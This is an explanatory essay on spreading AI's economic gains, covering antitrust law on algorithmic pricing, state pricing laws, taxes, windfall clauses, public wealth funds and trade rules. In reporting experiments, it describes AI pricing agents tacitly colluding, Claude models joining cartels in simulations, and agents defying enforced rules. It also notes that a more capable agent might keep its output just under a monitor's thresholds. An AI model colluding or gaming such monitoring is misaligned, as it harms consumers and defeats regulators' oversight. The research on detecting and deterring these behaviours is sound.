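Almost everyone has a reason to stop one group from dominating, including most people who are powerful today. Rival AI companies can expose each other's misconduct, and the two election networks spent much of their money opposing each other. But rivals can limit each other's power without protecting anyone else. Two companies might keep each other from taking over an industry while both replaced their workers, who would then lose their influence.

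The spread of technology protects better against a single dominant company or country than against concentrated ownership. Open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by months, and other developers have repeatedly copied new training methods. DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model partly on techniques from American companies. But copying a model does not transfer the leader's data centres, factories or shares, which would largely determine incomes once machines could do all the work.

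Governments can reduce that difference in ownership as long as voters control them. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier. High taxes can now discourage people from working hard or starting companies, but this effect will matter less if people no longer do that work. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Wide access to agents could help voters too. Sharp and colleagues point out that citizens' groups could use agents to draft policies and run campaigns that only well-funded organisations can manage now.

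Trammell and Patel also doubt that people need to be useful workers to keep political power. They suggest that societies could deliberately preserve ways for people to demand a say, much as people who stopped doing physical work started going to the gym. But they do not describe an institution that would do this.

Capital that can move abroad is a more immediate problem. Tax havens stay small today partly because they have few workers, so larger countries can punish them without much harm to themselves. In a fully automated economy, a haven could attract enough capital to outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Larger countries would have more power to enforce a common tax before that happened.

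## Which rules would spread the gains?

American states began regulating pricing software in 2025, but most of their laws target shared data and personalised prices, so they might often not cover independent agents that keep prices high. In experiments, penalties and a new competitor lowered agents' prices more than written instructions did. Taxes and public funds can also spread gains made without breaking any rule. Taxes are easier to collect if countries cooperate, although each country has reasons not to.

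### Why tacit collusion is usually legal

America's main competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The two drinks companies in the earlier example would break it if they promised each other to charge $1.92. If their agents settle on the same price without any promise, American courts generally treat that as lawful.

The lawyer Donald Turner defended this position in 1962, arguing that a judge can order rivals to stop talking to each other, but an order to ignore each other's prices would forbid something every sensible seller does. Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high, so penalties could lead them to choose differently.

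Turner's objection is weaker for pricing software, because investigators can run tests on a program that they cannot run on a manager. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a legal ban in 2018 on programs that sustain high prices by punishing rivals. An investigator could give a program data showing a rival's price cut, much as Calvano and colleagues did in their experiment, and see whether the program retaliates.

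Jason Hartline and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulators could instead audit a seller's data to see whether another price would have earned more. For example, a drinks company charging $1.92 could have made about $75 more a day by cutting its price to $1.66. If it passes up that money every day for a year, it is either using a poor pricing program or relying on its rival not to undercut it. A company charging the competitive price of $1.47 could not earn more by changing its price.

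Testing a program directly is harder when the program is a language model, because a small change in its instructions can change the prices it sets. A seller could submit one set of instructions for testing and use another in its shop.

### State laws on shared pricing software

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that it applies to any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and it bans coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes conspiracy cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs' complaints no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

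An early version of AB 325 would have banned supplying such an algorithm to two or more people with the intent that they use it to set prices, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Senate narrowed the bill. *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), from Aguiar-Curry's office, described it as protecting independent businesses from being forced to follow a shared algorithm.

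*California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (Mondaq, 2025) points out that the final law may cover little that was not already illegal, because it requires a conspiracy or coercion. Two shops that independently choose the same AI model and let it read each other's prices might both be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would be within the law if nobody had conspired with them or coerced them.

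New York's law covers only rented homes, but it deals differently with landlords who never actually agreed on rents. *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (New York State Senate, 2025) applies to software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses the information, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such a recommendation as having made an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord never spoke to another landlord. The software company can be liable too.

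The definition does not require the information to be private, so a court could apply the law to an AI agent that reads other landlords' public adverts and suggests a rent. This would cover some tacit collusion, but it could also catch a small landlord who used AI to do what other landlords do by reading the adverts themselves. Tools that use only one landlord's own data are generally safe, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). RealPage, the rent-software company, sued over the ban before it took effect in December 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025).

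Connecticut bans rent-setting software only if it uses competitors' non-public data. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). New Jersey comes closest to outlawing tacit collusion. From July 2027, it will prohibit "parallel pricing coordination" over rents, which includes tacit agreements, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) explains. Courts will have to decide whether two software agents that only react to each other's rents have made a tacit agreement.

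The oldest of these laws took effect only about a year ago, so there is little evidence yet of how they affect rents and prices.

### Limits on personalised prices

A second group of laws covers sellers that use customers' personal data to set individual prices. The table leaves out most of their exceptions.

| State | Who must comply | Main rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Most sellers | Label prices that an algorithm set using the customer's data | November 2025 |
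| Maryland | Large food shops and grocery delivery services | Do not use personal data to raise a customer's price | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Do not use personal data to set prices, except for certain discounts | July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Anyone selling groceries | Do not use personal data to vary prices, except for certain public discounts | August 2027 |

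New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to replace the label with a general ban on surveillance pricing, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. In November, business groups were urging the governor to veto the bill, and the state attorney general's office was defending it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). New York City's council has approved its own ban (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that would also have covered algorithms that set wages (Inside Privacy, *Dynamic Pricing*).

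The main objection to a ban is that personalised prices can help many customers, as in the ZipRecruiter experiment. Maryland tries to keep the discounts by banning only increases, but a seller may be able to get the same result by raising the standard price and offering selective discounts. A shop that wants to charge most people $5 for coffee and those who seem willing to pay more $6 could set the price at $6 and send everyone else a $1 voucher. New Jersey makes this harder by requiring shops to publish the conditions for a discount and apply them uniformly, but some customers will lose private offers they would have liked.

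Labels are a milder measure. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* reports that a federal judge upheld New York's labeling requirement against a free-speech challenge. But a customer who sees the label still doesn't know whether anyone else paid less. Finding out requires comparing prices across many customers, which linked shopping agents could do cheaply if shops gave them access.

Pattison and colleagues propose rules for platforms and the AI agents that use them. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and would have to use the mildest restriction available. For example, a shop with overloaded servers could limit how often each agent visited instead of banning them all. American law gives platforms much more freedom to restrict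 agents. In 2000, a court stopped an auction-comparison site from searching eBay with software that accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of eBay's traffic.

### The European and British approaches

EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. These practices include looser forms of cooperation but still require some contact between companies. In the Eturas case, decided in 2016, the operator of an online booking system in Lithuania told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts at 3 per cent. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have taken part. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm just as it is for an employee. But a company may still adapt to its rivals' prices on its own, so the ban largely does not cover independent agents that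 keep prices high. Since 2022, the EU has also required online sellers to disclose when they use automation to personalise prices.

Britain has a similar ban on agreements. In 2016 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined an online poster seller £163,371 because it and a rival had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

The CMA can also investigate a whole market and order changes even if nobody has broken the law. Its predecessor used this power in 2014, when it found that cement producers were coordinating without needing an explicit agreement. It ordered one of them to sell a plant to a new competitor and restricted the price announcements producers could send to customers. Germany gave its competition authority comparable powers in 2023. This approach suits tacit collusion better than searching for an agreement does,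 but a British investigation can take 18 months or more, and companies object to being made to sell property when they have done nothing illegal.

### Placing rules on the AI systems themselves

Korinek and Balwit would place some rules directly on AI systems, in case operators are dishonest or cannot make their systems do what they intend. Such rules can also make misconduct easier to detect. For example, bias is easier to prove in a lending algorithm that investigators can test than in the decisions of loan officers. Honest operators, such as shopkeepers who adopt a pricing model in good faith, could benefit too.

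Korinek and Balwit also suggest impact assessments, like those governments require before a motorway or an airport is built. An operator may not know who loses when its agent succeeds, and has little reason to find out. An assessment of a pricing agent could estimate how prices would change if every seller in a market used it.

Some developers already publish rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids it, without exception, from helping with the most extreme illegitimate seizures of power. For less extreme cases, it asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. In a negotiation, Claude is supposed to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. OpenAI's equivalent, the 2025 version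 of its Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life.

A model could follow these documents and still charge $1.92 because it expected its rival to do the same. Publishing a rule also does not ensure that a model will follow it. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude models joined cartels. Developers can also change their rules, and an operator who dislikes those rules can switch to an open-weight model.

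### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Garra tested three ways of lowering the prices that DeepSeek-V3.1 agents charged in the two-seller drinks market. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty the agents did not know about. The third was an extra seller that set random prices around the old competitive price of $1.47.

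The penalty grew with the amount a seller had overcharged. Each seller built up a record of its overcharges, and the chance of detection rose with the average price. The simulation multiplied the recorded overcharge by the chance of detection and deducted the result from the seller's profit. With a 5 per cent chance of detection and a recorded overcharge of $100, for example, the seller would lose $5 in that period. Garra based this design on a model by Harrington in which a fixed fine does not change a cartel's long-run price, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges.

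The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods, with the profit and undercutting prompts that Fish and colleagues used.

| Measure | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed a little over half of the overcharge and the hidden penalty removed most of it. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' notes that they had inferred a regulator existed. The agents seem to have learned only that high prices were less profitable than they looked.

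The third seller had the largest effect, but adding sellers does not always lower prices. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, three patient agents charged more than two. Garra's extra seller ignored its rivals' prices, so it could not join them in keeping prices high. A real extra seller would also have to produce and sell the drinks, so adding one is a much bigger intervention than a fine.

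These results come from one model and only seven runs for each combination of prompt and measure, so the exact prices are uncertain. The simulated regulator also knew the competitive price exactly. A real regulator would have to estimate it, and could punish companies whose costs had risen.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with enforced rules in a different market, where two companies each decided how much of two products to make. The companies could collude by dividing the market, so that each mostly made one product and faced little competition in it. The AI agents acting for the companies ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs of agents used the same model, and three used two different models.

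In one version the agents had no rules, and in another their instructions forbade collusion. In the third, a program monitored the companies' output for signs that they were dividing the market. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally suspended companies from the market temporarily. Companies could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again.

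| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Companies' average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Each version had 90 runs. The small improvement under the written ban was not reliable, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings.

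The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable for an agent that cares only about money:

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from collusion

Here *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty and *S* is the size of the penalty. If collusion adds $1,000 to a company's profit and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be at least $4,000.

The agents did not always obey the rules. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning, fine or suspension. Part of the fall in profit therefore came from the fines themselves. Another weakness is that the program checked for much the same patterns that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion. A more capable agent might learn to keep its output just within the limits while still holding prices up.

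The written ban on market division failed, although Köbis and colleagues found that an explicit ban reduced cheating. A model can easily recognise a false report of a die roll, but market division can emerge from many decisions that each look reasonable, so an agent may not realise that it is breaking its instructions.

Instructions can also make collusion worse. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically refining agents' instructions led to more stable tacit collusion, and the strategies carried over to markets the agents had not seen before. However, the refined instructions were in plain language, so an investigator who obtained them could read how the agents were coordinating. Requiring companies to keep records of their agents' instructions would cheaply preserve that evidence.

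### Taxes on AI and on capital

Rules against collusion don't address legal gains, such as the profit from replacing workers with cheaper machines. Korinek and Balwit prefer a tax to a ban when society wants to reduce an activity but not eliminate it. They suggest governments could tax excessive automation and give the revenue to workers who lose their jobs.

What a government taxes matters as much as the rate. Suppose an AI service costs $40 to provide and is worth $45 to a customer. A $10 tax on each use would raise the cost to $50, so the customer would stop using the service and the $5 gain would disappear. A tax on the provider's excess profit, or rent, would raise money without this loss. But working out how much of a company's profit is rent is harder than counting uses or tokens.

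The case for taxing automation is stronger where the tax system taxes machines less than labour. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best combination of taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent and the labour share by about 0.8 percentage points.

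A special tax on machines may be useful only for a time. In a model by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, the best policy taxes robots while the workforce still includes people who can no longer change occupation, then drops the tax to zero once those people have retired. The model assumes that younger people can move into work that machines do not do, an assumption that would fail if AI could do every job.

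### Promises to share a windfall

A windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020. Companies would sign before anyone knew which of them, if any, would earn such profits. Signing would cost them little at the time, because most would expect never to pay.

Suppose the clause takes 1 per cent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of any profit above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so the two thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A company with an annual profit of $3 trillion would owe $10.8 billion on the profit between the thresholds and $360 billion on the profit above them. Shared equally among 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $45 each.

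No company has ever earned close to $1.2 trillion in a year, so the clause would pay little unless AI made one company far richer than any before it. Unlike a national tax, the clause could send money to people in countries that have no AI companies. The main objection is that a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying, for example by moving profits to a subsidiary that had not signed.

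A company can change a promise to share its profits, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above investors' caps to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26 per cent. The non-profit now benefits from any growth in the company's value, but it would get a much smaller share of an enormous profit than under the original arrangement.

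### Public ownership

A public wealth fund owns part of companies and gives people a share of the profits. In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax, in shares, worth 2.5 per cent of their market value. He also proposed a tax on land, and wanted the proceeds of both taxes distributed to every adult.

Suppose a fund collected these shares and kept them. After ten years it would own about 22 per cent of each company (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If the companies were together worth $20 trillion, the fund's stake would be worth about $4.4 trillion. Paying out 4 per cent of that each year would give each of 340 million Americans about $520 a year. If AI tripled the companies' value, the payment would rise to roughly $1,550, even for people who owned no shares.

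The money comes from existing shareholders, whose stake falls from 100 to 78 per cent. They would have reason to oppose the tax or move their companies abroad. A government could avoid this by buying the shares at the market price, but the public would then pay for them, and would gain only if the shares later earned more than the government's borrowing costs.

Alaska has a smaller scheme, a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, most recently $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment but increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The payments are too small to show how people would respond to an income they could live on.

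Politicians can also cut such payments. Alaska's governor roughly halved the fund's dividend in 2016 when oil revenue fell, and the state's highest court ruled the next year that residents had no guaranteed right to the full amount. A cut like that would hurt people much more if they depended on a fund for most of their income.

### Publicly provided agents

Governments could also give people AI instead of money. In the earlier example, a household that used GPT-6 Sol for one task a day would pay $18 a month. Covering that for all 134 million American households would cost about $29 billion a year at list prices, or roughly $85 per person. The computing credits Krier suggests would work this way, while the equal budgets Tomašev and colleagues propose would share out particular resources instead.

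Huang and Xiao's car-rental simulation suggests that a modest agent could be worth this much to many households. But a publicly provided agent would help people less when they bargain against a company that could afford a stronger model. People may also distrust an agent the government chose when they need help to challenge a tax bill or a refused benefit. Credits that they could spend with any supplier would reduce this distrust, although some suppliers might also earn commissions from sellers.

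### What trade rules forbid

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit some of the ways a government can gain at other countries' expense. Members agree not to raise tariffs above set ceilings and, with some exceptions, to charge every other member the same rate. The rules also prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods, and generally forbid bans and quotas on exports.

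WTO rules mostly allow export taxes, so the finance ministry's tax on its mineral would be legal unless the country had given up the right to impose it. China gave up most such taxes when it joined the WTO in 2001. In 2014 it lost a case over its export taxes and quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and it removed those taxes and quotas in 2015.

Some evidence suggests that joining the WTO restrains countries. Christian Broda, Nuno Limão and David Weinstein studied 15 countries before they joined and found that they set tariffs about 9 percentage points higher on goods whose foreign suppliers had few other markets than on goods whose suppliers could easily sell elsewhere. A government trying to improve its terms of trade would set tariffs this way, with or without an AI agent to calculate them.

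Two gaps in the WTO system matter especially for AI. Members can restrict trade to protect their essential security, and the United States uses this exception to defend its controls on chips. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges, so a country that loses a case can keep the decision from taking legal force by appealing it.

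Competition law can also leave foreign buyers unprotected. Since 1918 the United States has let exporters form associations that fix prices abroad, if they register and do not harm competition at home. A government that would punish AI agents for overcharging its own citizens may have little interest in stopping them from overcharging foreigners.

### Why countries are tempted to defect

Countries have a reason to break an agreement on taxing AI profits, much as they do with an agreement on tariffs, because a country that taxes less than its neighbours can attract their companies. Such an agreement lasts longer if it removes the gain from breaking it.

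The global minimum tax, which about 140 countries agreed to in principle in 2021, sets a minimum rate of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. It was designed to discourage them from reporting profits in tax havens. Suppose a company reports $1 billion of profit in a haven that charges 5 per cent. The haven collects $50 million, and the company's home country can collect the missing $100 million. The company then gains nothing from the haven's lower rate, so the haven might as well charge 15 per cent and keep all the money.

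In January 2026 the countries taking part in the global minimum tax agreed to exempt American multinationals from the top-up taxes that other governments charge on profits earned elsewhere. The United States had threatened to retaliate with taxes of its own. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the exemption weakens the minimum tax where AI profits are likely to be largest. Other countries accepted it partly because a dispute with the United States could have cost them more than the tax revenue they gave up.

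No treaty requires countries that profit from AI to share the money with the rest of the world. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not how countries divide the income. A voluntary promise would probably raise little. In 1970 the United Nations adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2024 only four of the main donors, Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden, met it.
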